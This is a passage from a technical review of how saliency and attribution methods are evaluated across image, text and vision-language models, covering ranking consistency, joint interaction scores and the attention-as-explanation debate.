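### Where the common metrics stopped being common

When Li and colleagues compare how much each metric varies across methods, they show all five metrics for the image models but only three for the text models: the average fall, the area between the curves and the consensus score. They show only two for RoBERTa, because its vocabulary differs from that of the other models, so its maps have scores for different tokens and can't be averaged with theirs. Converting token scores to word scores, as *ABLE* does, would have solved this.

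The patch test has no text version in the benchmark. holyseven's code, *M4 XAI Benchmark*, trains networks on yellow patches only for images and fine-tunes the text models on film reviews. The invented tokens that Bastings and colleagues planted in reviews would have been a natural text equivalent.

The text comparison also omits infidelity. This metric is hard to compare even between image models because it depends on the scale of the saliency scores. Its standard deviation across methods was 86.5 on VGG16, while the axis of the chart for the other networks ended at 0.2.

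The totals for text therefore probably combine three metrics, and those for images five. Leaving out one metric can change which method ranks first, as it does for ResNet-50.

### Ten metrics on twelve tasks

*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compares saliency methods on six image tasks, four text tasks and two tasks with tabular data. The image tasks pair each of two datasets, ImageNet and a set of retinal scans, with ResNet-50, EfficientNet and DeiT, a vision transformer. The text tasks pair IMDb reviews and AG News each with an LSTM and a transformer. Ten metrics rank the methods on each task, and each method's result is its average rank. Four of the metrics remove parts of the input and correlate the scores of those parts with the change in output. The other six remove or restore parts in order of score.

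DeepFaith is a network that Guo and colleagues trained to produce saliency maps. They collected maps from existing methods, discarded those that did badly on any of the ten metrics, and trained the network on the rest. They also trained it directly to make its scores correlate with the effects of removal. DeepFaith came first or joint first on all 12 tasks, but they had used the same ten metrics to select its training data, so these results are weak evidence that it is better in other respects. Guo and colleagues prove that a single map can be optimal on all ten metrics, but to do so they assume that one map predicts the effects of every choice of removals as well as possible.

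The ranks of the established methods are more useful here, although the ten metrics are not all independent. One metric averages the fall in the output during removal, and another averages the output that remains. For DeiT on retinal scans, the two add up to between 0.99 and 1.00 for every method. A third metric differs from the first by at most 0.006, so the average rank counts almost the same measurement three times.

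Six established methods appear in both the image and the text tasks: the plain gradient, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, occlusion (which covers one part of the input at a time), LIME and KernelSHAP. The plain gradient's results differ most clearly between the two. It did worse than both integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on all six image tasks, where its average rank was between 10.6 and 13.2 among 15 methods. It beat DeepLIFT on all four text tasks, though on one by only 0.1.

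Some of the other differences may come from the settings. Occlusion covered a window 50 pixels wide on images but a single token on text, where it was best or tied for best among the established methods on three of four tasks. LIME and KernelSHAP used ten altered copies of each input, although some texts had up to 500 tokens. LIME needed about 1,000 copies in the tests by Bastings and colleagues, so the maps made from only ten are probably mostly noise.

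The results also show signs of errors. The appendix lists identical scores for two image tasks, but the main table gives those tasks different average ranks. On AG News, the plain gradient and integrated gradients have the same scores to three decimal places on at least eight of the ten metrics for each model. The two methods must have ranked the tokens almost identically, which would be surprising if both worked as intended.

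### How far rankings move among image models

A change in how saliency methods rank between image and text models means little unless we know how much their rankings vary among image models. Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, measured this variation with eight saliency methods, six convolutional networks and four image datasets. They removed pixels from most to least important or in reverse, and ranked the methods by the area under the accuracy curve.

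For three networks and three datasets, they calculated the rank correlation between every pair of settings and called it strong if it exceeded 0.8:

| What changed | Strong correlations |
|---|---|
| The network, on the same dataset | 2 of 18 |
| The dataset, with the same type of network | 5 of 18 |
| Removing the least relevant pixels first instead of the most relevant | 0 of 9 |

Guided backpropagation was among the better methods for VGG-19 on ImageNet but third-worst for the same model on food photographs. ROAD, which blends the gaps left by removed pixels into the image, did not help. It produced no strong correlations in four settings that Duan and colleagues chose at random.

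Two random rankings of eight methods exceed the 0.8 threshold only about 1 per cent of the time, so even 2 of 18 is more than chance would produce. For a ResNet-18 trained on satellite images, the rankings after 100 and 150 passes through the data were also almost the same as after 200. The instability therefore comes from differences between networks and datasets, not simply from noise in the test.

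In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) introduced LATEC, a benchmark of 17 saliency methods and 20 metrics. It covers ordinary images, three-dimensional medical scans and point clouds (objects described by the positions of points on their surface), with three datasets and three architectures for each. The methods' rankings generally carried over between datasets and architectures but changed substantially between the three kinds of input. The exceptions were Grad-CAM and related methods, whose ranks also varied with the architecture.

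The two studies may disagree because they tested different kinds of methods and used metrics differently. Duan and colleagues tested eight methods that all send a signal backwards through the network, while Klein and colleagues included methods as different as LIME and attention rollout. More varied methods may differ more in quality, and large differences are easier to reproduce than small ones. Klein and colleagues also based their LATEC conclusion on many metrics, while Duan and colleagues compared rankings from one metric at a time.

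LIME's average rank on the faithfulness metrics varied widely with the kind of input, from 14.7 of 17 on images to 8.8 of 17 on medical scans and 5.2 of 14 on point clouds. Klein and colleagues attribute the differences to the lower dimensionality of point clouds and the difficulty of dividing images into suitable regions. LIME scored squares of 16 by 16 pixels on images but individual points on point clouds. Text resembles point clouds in this respect because its tokens are ready-made units.

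Even within images, a method's rank can depend heavily on the size of the unit the test removes. Occlusion, which scores whole regions, ranked 3rd of 17 when the test removed square patches and 15th when it removed 50 pixels at a time. Faithfulness metrics also often disagreed about a method on the same network and dataset. The standard deviation of a method's rank across metrics was about 3.4 places, compared with 4.9 for random ranks.

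LATEC leaves out language. Klein and colleagues consider a large comparison that includes language infeasible because language has its own saliency methods and metrics. The two studies that attempted one applied only five or six methods to both images and text.

### Do images and text differ more than two image models?

The table gives a rough answer based on published results. It shows the average Spearman correlation between the rankings of the shared methods for pairs of image models or tasks, pairs of text models or tasks, and pairs with one of each. The values for Li and colleagues come from their combined totals for transformers, and those for Guo and colleagues come from average ranks.

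| Study | Shared methods | Image–image | Text–text | Image–text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 5 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| The same, without SmoothGrad | 4 | 0.77 | −0.04 | 0.06 |
| Guo and colleagues | 6 | 0.42 | 0.39 | −0.09 |
| The same, without LIME and KernelSHAP | 4 | 0.60 | 0.61 | −0.25 |

In both studies, rankings changed more between images and text than within either. The M4 result is fragile, however, because the text models agreed with one another mainly in ranking SmoothGrad last. Without SmoothGrad, their rankings were no more similar to one another than to those of the vision transformers. The agreement among vision transformers is also inflated, because the top two methods are versions of the same method.

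The rankings of saliency methods in M4 differed as much among convolutional networks as they did between image and text transformers. For the three methods tested on all five networks, the average correlation between rankings was 0.10. This figure is crude because three methods can be ranked in only six ways, but it agrees with what Duan and colleagues found.

Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad are the only two methods with totals for all 14 models. Integrated gradients did better than SmoothGrad on all five text models and on four of the five convolutional networks, but on only one of the four vision transformers. In this comparison, the convolutional networks resemble the text models more than the vision transformers.

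Guo and colleagues' results are stronger evidence of a difference between images and text. Removing the two noisiest methods raised agreement within images and within text, and lowered agreement between the two. But the occlusion settings and the coincidence on AG News affect the remaining four methods, and the six image tasks come from only two datasets.

Metric results probably differ more between images and text than between two typical image models, but nobody has isolated how much more, because every comparison also changes something else. ImageNet has 1,000 classes while film reviews have two, which changes how far the model's output can fall. In their ordered tests, Guo and colleagues removed a sixteenth of an image at each step but ten tokens of a text.

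A cleaner experiment would compare a vision transformer on images of 196 patches with a text transformer on reviews of about 200 tokens. It would give both models a two-class task and remove patches and tokens in the same way, for example by switching off attention to them. Another option is to use a model that accepts both images and text. *Tracing the Evidence* applies the same insertion and deletion scores to image tokens alone and to image and text tokens together, with the same model in both cases.

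## Models that read an image and a text together

A vision-language model takes an image and a text and usually answers in text. An image encoder turns patches of the image into vectors, which the language model reads in one sequence with the words of the question. A researcher can therefore remove patches in one test and words in the next while keeping the model, question, answer and saliency method the same. This eliminates most of the differences that weakened comparisons between image classifiers and text classifiers. Some differences remain. An image has hundreds of patches while a question may have only ten words, and removed patches and words still need different fillers.

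### Removing patches and removing words

In *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026) ran this comparison on three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters: LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL. They used all the questions in three datasets. RePOPE has questions about whether an object is present, such as "Is there a person in the image?" CVBench has multiple-choice questions on topics such as the number of objects, and MMStar has multiple-choice questions meant to be impossible to answer without the image.

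Ky and colleagues used eight saliency methods to rank image patches and question words, with a random ranking as a baseline. Two of the methods, TAM and LLaVA-CAM, were designed for vision-language models. The researchers replaced patches with heavily blurred copies and words with padding tokens, in steps of 10 per cent, and tracked the probability of the model's original answer. They gave each method an image score and a text score, each calculated as the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, with the other input left intact.

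To compare the two rankings of the methods, they used Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Including the random baseline, the two rankings cover nine methods, which form 36 pairs. Over all the data, τ was −0.06, with 17 pairs in the same order in both rankings and 19 in opposite orders. τ was 0.22 on RePOPE and 0.50 on MMStar, and none of the three values differed significantly from zero. Ky and colleagues conclude that tests on one input at a time are unreliable for these models.

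The overall τ of −0.06 probably understates the agreement. Averaging the published scores over the three models reproduces the τ values for RePOPE and MMStar and gives 0.39 for CVBench, so the correlation is positive on every dataset. Averaging over the datasets as well, with equal weights, gives an overall τ of 0.44, so the −0.06 must come from a different way of pooling the results. With nine methods, τ for unrelated rankings typically lies within about 0.27 of zero, so these data don't settle whether the rankings agree.

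Even a true correlation of zero between image and text scores would not show that either test is faulty, because a method may be better at ranking image patches than words. On CVBench, for example, attention rollout had the second-highest average image score and the seventh-highest text score, and both scores could be correct.

### When the text gives the answer away

Ky and colleagues blame the disagreement on redundancy between the image and the text. *Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning* (2026) uses a photograph of lor mee, a noodle dish, to illustrate how information can be divided between the two. A caption that names the dish is redundant with the photograph. The question "Does the image contain food?" can be answered only from the image. A question that asks for the dish's name and whether it is common in Singapore requires the image and the text together, which researchers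 call synergy.

Redundancy flattens the deletion curve. Suppose a model answers "yellow" to "What colour is the banana?" and "red" to "What colour is the car?", and in both cases a saliency map correctly ranks the object's patches first. With invented probabilities, the image test might go as follows:

| Patches removed | "Yellow" (banana) | "Red" (car) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.94 | 0.40 |
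| 20% | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| 100% | 0.92 | 0.10 |

The average fall over the four removals is 0.02 for the banana and 0.75 for the car. The model can almost get the answer from the word "banana" alone, so the probability stays above 0.9 whichever patches the test removes. A random map would score about as well as the correct one. In the extreme case that Ky and colleagues analyse, the image or the text alone is enough for a probability of 1, so every map gets the worst possible deletion score and the best possible insertion score.

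They also show a nearly flat curve for the question "Is there a tennis racket?". They used a human-drawn box around the racket as the ideal map, but the model may have relied on something outside the box.

Their results for Qwen2.5-VL are harder to attribute to redundancy. On all three datasets, the image scores of all eight methods and the random baseline lay between −0.005 and 0.008. Under random removal, however, the scores varied from one question to the next about as much as they did for LLaVA, on which some methods did clearly better than chance. They should have varied little if the text had made the image unnecessary. Removing patches evidently changed Qwen's output, but no method chose patches better than chance. An error in matching saliency scores to patches would produce this pattern.

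Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, ran an image deletion test on the same Qwen model, using captions instead of short answers. They scaled the log-likelihood of the model's caption so that the intact image scored 100 and a blank one 0. After they removed the top 30 per cent of the pixels, the score was 53 for AttnLRP and 78 for Grad-CAM. An instruction to describe an image contains no information about what the image shows, so this clear difference between the methods is consistent with the redundancy explanation, but also with an error in the other experiment.

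Ky and colleagues attribute the low correlation on RePOPE to models relying on only one input. *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) gives this limited support. Across 20 vision-language models, predictions on MMStar and POPE (the source of RePOPE) drew more on synergy than on information found only in the text. On MMMU and two other benchmarks, more than 60 per cent of the information came only from the text. This comparison does not directly measure redundancy.

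Questions whose correct answer is "no" may also flatten the curve. If a photograph contains no tennis racket, there are no racket patches to remove, and a model that outputs "no" by default will still do so after the whole image has been removed.

### How much these models rely on the text

Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, measured the text's share of the total importance. They estimated a Shapley value φⱼ for every patch and every text token, averaged it over the tokens of the answer, and computed

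text share = Σ_text |φⱼ| / (Σ_text |φⱼ| + Σ_image |φⱼ|)

Parcalabescu and Frank chose the patch size so that the image and the text had similar numbers of units. On 100 questions from VQA, a dataset of questions about photographs, the text share ranged from 85 to 97 per cent across four models with 7 billion parameters each. When the models explained their answers, the text share was 1 to 30 percentage points lower, and the drops were larger when they reasoned before answering. Parcalabescu and Frank leave open whether the heavy reliance on text comes from the models' training and architecture or from cues in the questions.

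A model with a text share of 90 per cent may still need the image to answer. The question determines whether the answer should be a colour or a number, so removing words can change the output drastically even if the answer comes from the photograph. *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (2025) adds that the measure discards the direction of each effect, doesn't capture interactions, and is sensitive to how the test masks its inputs.

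The models' accuracy is separate evidence that they rely on text. Parcalabescu and Frank asked four models to choose between a correct caption and a slightly altered one, and the models were right 79 to 88 per cent of the time. When the models saw one caption and judged whether it matched the image, accuracy fell to between 50 and 76 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With two captions side by side, a model can often pick the more plausible sentence without using the image.

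*Tracing the Evidence* reports that saliency methods that score image patches and words together can underrate the visual evidence relative to the text. Its method, VTRACE, rescales the two sets of scores according to how much each input changes the likelihood of the response, then ranks patches and words in a single list.

*Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) describes how separate saliency maps for the image and the text can mislead. In the paper's example, a model diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray and a doctor's notes, but it relies on the phrase "common cold" and ignores the X-ray. A heatmap of the lungs beside a list of highlighted symptoms would suggest that the model used both. Agarwal argues that researchers should stop relying on separate explanations for models with several kinds of input.

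He proposes that an explanation should change when a neutral input replaces the image or the text, and that small changes to one input should hardly affect the explanation of the other. His third requirement combines sufficiency and comprehensiveness, but he applies them to one input at a time, so even a very good explanation of the banana answer would fail on comprehensiveness.

### A joint score from four runs of the model

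Ky and colleagues instead test whether the top patches and top words have a joint effect. If their effects were independent, removing both would lower the probability by the sum of the two separate falls. The joint score is the difference between that sum and the actual fall. Let f(I, T) be the probability with the image I and text T intact, and let I⁻ and T⁻ be the inputs without their top-ranked parts. Then

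[f(I, T) − f(I⁻, T)] + [f(I, T) − f(I, T⁻)] − [f(I, T) − f(I⁻, T⁻)]

= f(I, T) − f(I⁻, T) − f(I, T⁻) + f(I⁻, T⁻)

Here are the four runs for the two colour questions when the test removes the top 10 per cent of the patches and the word "banana" or "car":

| Input | "Yellow" (banana) | "Red" (car) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything kept | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Patches removed | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Word removed | 0.85 | 0.35 |
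| Both removed | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Joint score | −0.64 | 0.40 |

For the car, the separate falls are 0.55 and 0.60, which add up to 1.15. Removing both parts together causes a fall of only 0.75, so the joint score is the difference, 0.40. Removing either part alone causes most of that fall because the model needs both.

The full metric repeats this calculation for every share of patches and words removed. It also does this in reverse, starting from a blurred image and a masked question and restoring the top-ranked parts. The final score is the average of the two areas. With K steps, this takes 6K + 2 runs per map.

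The joint score approximates the Shapley interaction index, which averages the same four-term difference over all combinations of the remaining patches and words. To check the approximation, Ky and colleagues treated the top patches as one unit and the top words as another, and divided the remaining patches and words into six mixed groups, which left 2⁸ = 256 combinations, few enough to test them all. Over 200 questions, the rank correlation between the joint score and the index was 0.92, and computing the joint score took 11 seconds, compared with 281 for the index. Part of this agreement arises because the two differences that the joint score uses also make up two sevenths of the index's total weight. The check also compares one measure of interaction with another, so it can't show that a higher score means a more faithful map.

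These are the average joint scores over the three models:

| Method | CVBench | MMStar | RePOPE | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.069 | 0.096 | 0.068 | 0.073 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.075 | 0.103 | 0.083 | 0.084 |
| Input × gradient | 0.092 | 0.112 | 0.083 | 0.090 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.084 | 0.109 | 0.085 | 0.089 |
| Attention rollout | 0.103 | 0.133 | 0.090 | 0.101 |
| Rollout with gradients | 0.110 | 0.137 | 0.081 | 0.099 |
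| AttnLRP | 0.099 | 0.128 | 0.095 | 0.102 |
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.074 | 0.102 | 0.079 | 0.081 |
| TAM | 0.082 | 0.114 | 0.070 | 0.081 |

The three methods based on attention did best. LLaVA-CAM and TAM, the two designed for vision-language models, beat the random ranking by only 0.008. Ky and colleagues suspect that these two behave like object detectors and mark whatever stands out. For a question about how many scarves an image contained, both marked a bright red mat on the ground.

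All the differences are small. AttnLRP's lead over the random ranking is 0.029, while the scores for a single method have a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.14 across questions. The lead is statistically significant because the datasets are large. Some settings may also have affected how the methods ranked. Integrated gradients used only five steps, and AttnLRP omitted a recommended rule for the image layers because it caused numerical errors.

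Ky and colleagues' explanation for the weak results of LLaVA-CAM and TAM is also doubtful. They write that such methods rank higher in the image test by marking conspicuous objects, but the average image scores of both were below random on RePOPE and CVBench. In the caption test by Gong and colleagues, TAM had the highest insertion score of any method when 15 per cent of the pixels were restored, though AttnLRP was clearly better on deletion.

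### What the joint score rewards

The joint score does not solve the problem of redundancy. In the banana example, the map correctly marks the banana and the word "banana" but scores −0.64. In the extreme case where either input alone is enough, a perfect map scores 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. A map that ranks the decisive patch and word last would score close to 0, because the test removes or restores them only at the end. The deletion test does not distinguish between these two maps, while the joint score ranks the wrong one higher.

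*Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) notes a related problem with the Shapley interaction index. A value of zero or below may mean that two parts carry the same evidence or that they work against each other. The paper therefore scores redundancy separately, with a high score when one part alone is strong evidence and the two together add little to it.

A different problem arises if f ignores the image. Then f(I⁻, T) equals f(I, T) and f(I⁻, T⁻) equals f(I, T⁻), so the four terms cancel and every map scores zero, even one that correctly gives all the importance to the words. For the pneumonia model that ignores the X-ray, a score of zero would be a useful warning about the model, but it would not help anyone choose a saliency method.

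A method must also rank both patches and words well to get a high score. One with an excellent image map and a poor word ranking may get a low score, even if its user only wants to know which part of the image mattered. A method can, however, score well without producing a map specific to the answer. Attention rollout, which gives the same map whichever answer is being explained, came within 0.001 of first place.

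### Models with known reasoning

Agarwal also called for artificial tasks in which the contribution of each input is known. Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) built such a task in *GridVQA-X*, using grids of coloured shapes and questions such as "How many blue pentagons are left of the red circle?" They trained two copies of MDETR, a transformer that links phrases to objects in an image, each on a different version of the data.

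In the first version, the grid also contains blue pentagons that are not to the left of the circle. If there are four to the left and three to the right, a model that ignores "left of" answers seven instead of four. In the second version, all the blue pentagons are to the left, so counting them all always gives the right answer. The two versions therefore teach a model different ways of answering the same kind of question.

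The model trained on the second version was right 100 per cent of the time on that version and 49 per cent of the time on the first, where the other model was right almost every time. On sparse grids, the model trained on the second version correctly answered 8 per cent of counting questions with two reference objects, such as the red circle. It still correctly answered every question that involved no positions or comparisons, so it had learned to recognise colours and shapes but not to apply the spatial relation.

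Belsare and colleagues then measured the share of each map's total absolute score that fell on the objects that determine the correct answer. For MultiViz, a gradient-based method, the share was about 0.44 for both models. For MultiSHAP, which scores pairs of patches and words by their Shapley interactions, it was 0.616 for the model that reasons correctly and 0.689 for the one that uses the shortcut. They conclude that MultiSHAP favours shortcuts.

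But these figures come from running each model on its own version of the data. The shortcut version has no misplaced pentagons, so a method that marks every blue pentagon puts more of its score on the right objects. Belsare and colleagues also ran the shortcut model on the first version, which allows a fairer comparison of the two models on the same grids. MultiSHAP did mark misplaced objects in the first version, which is better evidence that it missed the spatial relation.

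Two other methods, EMAP and the joint score of Ky and colleagues, estimate how much of a model's output depends on combining the image and the text. EMAP approximates the model by the sum of an image part and a text part, and attributes the remainder to interaction. It attributed about 60 per cent of the shortcut model's predictive power to interaction. Belsare and colleagues regard this as a false finding, but even a model that takes the shortcut has to combine the phrase "blue pentagons" with the image to count them. EMAP may therefore have correctly detected that the model uses both inputs together, though this doesn't show whether the model understands "left of". The joint score has the same limitation.

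Belsare and colleagues also expected the interaction to increase with the number of reference objects. But as the number rose from one to three, EMAP's estimate for the correctly reasoning model fell from 0.821 to 0.673, and the estimate from the other method, InterSHAP, fell from 0.921 to 0.629. It isn't clear that the share of the output due to interaction has to rise, since even the simplest question requires both inputs. The eight methods that Ky and colleagues tested include none of these five, so neither ranking can be used to check the other.

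### Scoring pairs of patches and words

A single score per patch cannot show which word the patch goes with. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, therefore score pairs as well. Their method, FIxLIP, explains models such as CLIP, which measure how well a caption matches an image. For a set M of patches and words that remain visible, it predicts the similarity as

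e₀ + Σ eᵢ + Σ eᵢⱼ

where the first sum runs over the single parts in M and the second over the pairs.

They extended two tests to such explanations. Their pointing game combines four photographs into one image and names one or more of the objects in the text. The word for an object should have positive pair scores with the patches of its own photograph and negative ones with the rest. The result is the share of the total absolute pair score that has the correct sign:

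| Method | 1 object named | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP (single scores) | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values (single scores) | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| XCLIP (pair scores) | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP with Shapley interactions | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

A random baseline scores 0.25. With four objects, every quarter of the image matters, so a map that gives each patch a single score marks all four quarters and cannot connect each quarter to its word. The map scores low because of this format, and it may still be right about how much each patch matters.

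The deletion test needs a new way to choose what to remove when a method scores pairs as well as single parts. Suppose parts A, B and C have single scores of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, and the pair B and C adds another 0.3. The best single part is A, but the best two are B and C, with a total of 0.7, so no fixed order of removal gives the best set at both sizes. Baniecki and colleagues instead search at each size for the sets with the highest and lowest predicted similarity, run the model on both, and measure the area between the two resulting curves. FIxLIP did better than XCLIP in this test, although XCLIP had done best in the pointing game with two or more objects. XCLIP scores only pairs of a patch and a word, and leaves out the effects of single parts and of pairs within the image or the text.

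Their third test draws random sets of visible parts and computes the rank correlation between the predicted and actual similarity. Such a test can handle redundancy. If either a patch or a word is enough for an output of 1, the explanation can give each a score of 1 and the pair a score of −1. It then correctly predicts an output of 1 when one or both remain and 0 when neither does. The explanation therefore predicts a flat deletion curve, so finding one would support it.

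This takes a lot of computation because there are so many pairs. An image of 196 patches and a text of 30 tokens have 25,425 pairs, and the experiments used up to 2²¹, or about two million, combinations of masked images and texts. This is feasible for CLIP because it encodes the image and the text separately, so 1,000 masked images and 1,000 masked texts yield a million similarity values from 2,000 encodings. The models that Ky and colleagues tested process patches and words in one sequence and would need a separate run for each combination.

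## Why vision and language research test differently

Vision and language researchers have mostly tested saliency methods in separate literatures, using different models, datasets and software. Language researchers have borrowed more tests from vision than vision researchers have from language.

### When the tests crossed over

| Test or remedy | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Removing parts in order of their scores | 2015 | 2016 |
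| Filling gaps with likely content | 2017 | 2020 |
| Randomising weights or labels | 2018 | 2021 |
| Removing parts and retraining | 2018 | 2021 |
| Statistical check for distribution shift | 2022 | 2024 |

Deletion tests moved from image models to text models almost at once, but randomisation and retraining tests took three years. In 2021, Kokhlikyan and colleagues wrote that researchers had evaluated gradient-based methods mainly on vision models. In another paper from that year, Madsen and colleagues knew of only limited use of ROAR, a retraining test, on text. Their basic adaptation was simply to replace the grey pixel with a mask token. They preferred this to deleting the word because deletion changes the length of the text.

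In 2020, Kim and colleagues wrote that vision researchers had discussed distribution shift but that, to their knowledge, nobody had raised it for language. This was only narrowly true, since Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, called the shift a known problem with erasing words and cited the original ROAR study on images. Language researchers evidently knew of the problem by then but had no remedy of their own.

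Kim and colleagues borrowed two metrics from vision as well as the remedy. They adapted the deletion curve from RISE, and they turned intersection over union into a score for words, defined as the share of a sentence's positive words that appear among its ten highest-scored tokens. On this score, their method reached 0.72, compared with 0.64 for replacing tokens with padding. Both figures are less impressive than they look, because ten tokens chosen at random from a 20-token sentence would include half of its positive words on average.

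Fewer tests have moved from language research to vision research than the other way. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, applied comprehensiveness and sufficiency to models that steer a robot through photographed buildings by following written instructions. These models retain information from earlier steps, so removing "living" from "Go to the living room" at the second step may have no effect. They therefore removed the words from the start and forced the robot along its original route up to the step they wanted to explain. This kept the camera views the same, so any change in the next move came from the missing words.

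Chen and colleagues found that attention maps were not faithful. They used the scores from *ERASER* on a task that involves vision, but they scored and removed only the words of the instruction, never parts of the camera views. Agarwal's 2025 proposal for models with several kinds of input would apply both scores to images as well.

### The dispute over attention

While vision researchers were randomising weights and retraining networks, language researchers were arguing about attention. Many text classifiers at the time were recurrent networks with one attention layer, which gave each token a weight αₜ. These attention weights summed to 1, so they looked like a ready-made saliency map, and many papers presented them as one.

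The output of such a classifier is

ŷ = σ(θ · Σₜ αₜhₜ)

where hₜ is the network's vector for token t, θ is a set of learned weights and σ converts the result to a probability. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether the weights αₜ show which words were responsible for the output.

The first test compared attention with gradients and with the effect of leaving out one word at a time. The average Kendall's τ between attention and gradients was 0.37 on IMDB film reviews and about 0.1 on messages about hockey and baseball. Gradients and the leave-one-out scores agreed with each other more closely than either did with attention. In a simpler model that did not mix neighbouring words before the attention layer, τ rose to about 0.65 on both datasets.

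Second, Jain and Wallace changed only the attention weights of a trained model. In one negative review, the original weights concentrated on "waste". They found other weights that concentrated on "was" and gave the same output, 0.01. Even shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They argued that "waste" and "was" could not both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either one would mislead.

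This can happen because a recurrent network mixes information from the whole review into every hₜ. If θ · hₜ in the formula is about −4.6 for every token, including "was", then any weighted average is also about −4.6, and the output is about 0.01 whatever the weights are. DeYoung and colleagues also suspect that this mixing is why attention fails as an explanation.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison with gradients but rejected the second experiment. The trained network computes its attention weights from the text, and nobody had shown that it could produce the substitute weights. Finding new weights separately for each review was also too easy, since an average IMDB review has 179 weights to adjust and the model outputs a single number. Even if other weights would work, the model did use the original ones, so attention might be one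 valid explanation among several.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. One fixed all the attention weights at the same value. On AG News this lowered the F1 score only from 0.964 to 0.960, so they dropped the dataset, reasoning that attention can't explain a model that doesn't need it. Another test trained several copies of the classifier from different random starting weights, to see how much attention varies from that change alone. Attention varied a great deal for one class of the Diabetes records, which made Jain and Wallace's substitute attention weights less remarkable.

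For the remaining tests, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete "adversary", a model that had to make similar predictions with different attention. They then gave each set of attention weights to a simple model that processes every word separately, and measured how well it classified. These are the F1 scores:

| Dataset | LSTM, learned attention | LSTM, equal weights | Simple model, equal weights | Simple model, LSTM's attention | Simple model, adversary's attention |
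|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

The LSTM's attention weights helped the simple model on every dataset, so they are not arbitrary. The adversary's weights were much less useful, except on Anemia, where they were equally useful. This test shows that attention finds words that are informative about the label, but not that the LSTM relied on those words, which faithfulness requires.

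### How the dispute shaped testing on text

Jacovi and Goldberg traced part of the disagreement to unstated assumptions. Jain and Wallace assumed that similar inputs with similar outputs should have similar explanations. The reply relied more on the assumption that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg also objected to treating faithfulness as pass or fail. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so a determined critic can always find a counterexample. They asked researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input.

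Bastings and Filippova questioned the use of attention as an explanation. If a developer wants to know which words mattered, saliency methods address that question directly because they follow the computation from input to output. Attention describes one point in the middle of that computation, where information from different words has already mixed. Computing a gradient takes one line of code, so convenience is not a good argument for attention either.

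Their advice had less experimental support than this suggests. When Madsen and colleagues ran recursive ROAR on the same type of LSTM and on datasets from the original dispute, no method was consistently better than the others, so gradient-based methods had no general advantage over attention. This result fits the call to judge faithfulness by degree better than it fits the claim in either 2019 title.

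Later tests also drew on people and materials from the dispute. Jain and Wallace co-wrote *ERASER*, which appeared in the same year. Bastings went on to plant artificial tokens in film reviews. Madsen and colleagues could make their comparison because most studies of attention had used the same models and datasets.

Vision had no comparable dispute at the time. The image classifiers in the main tests of 2018 were convolutional networks such as Inception and ResNet-50, which have no attention layer to read as a map. Vision researchers worried mainly about their finding that different models could produce the same map, and a natural way to test for that is to randomise the model. Language researchers had found that one prediction was compatible with many maps, which leads more naturally to asking which words the prediction needs.

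The dispute was never clearly resolved. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) considered only tasks where attention agrees well with gradients, and concluded from experiments with people that attention still did not work as an explanation. However, they measured trust and reliance, and people can distrust a map even when it is faithful to the model. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no conclusive theoretical support for either side. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) still defends attention as a partial explanation of legal predictions, and tests this by removing the sentences with the highest attention weights.

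### Which causes fit the dates

Each field compared its saliency maps with the annotations it already had. Vision researchers had boxes and outlines from object detection. Language researchers had been collecting rationales since at least 2007, originally to train better classifiers, and DeYoung and colleagues cite evidence that asking annotators for them adds little work on some tasks. The supply of annotations probably shaped the tests, since *ERASER* consists largely of existing datasets. It can't explain why randomisation and retraining tests spread slowly, because they don't need annotations.

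The computation required is a poor explanation for the delay in retraining, since the original ROAR study trained thousands of image networks and the small text models that Madsen and colleagues retrained probably needed less. Computation matters more in later work. Chen and colleagues rejected a test that needed a new model for each saliency method because of the computation involved, and large language models require far more.

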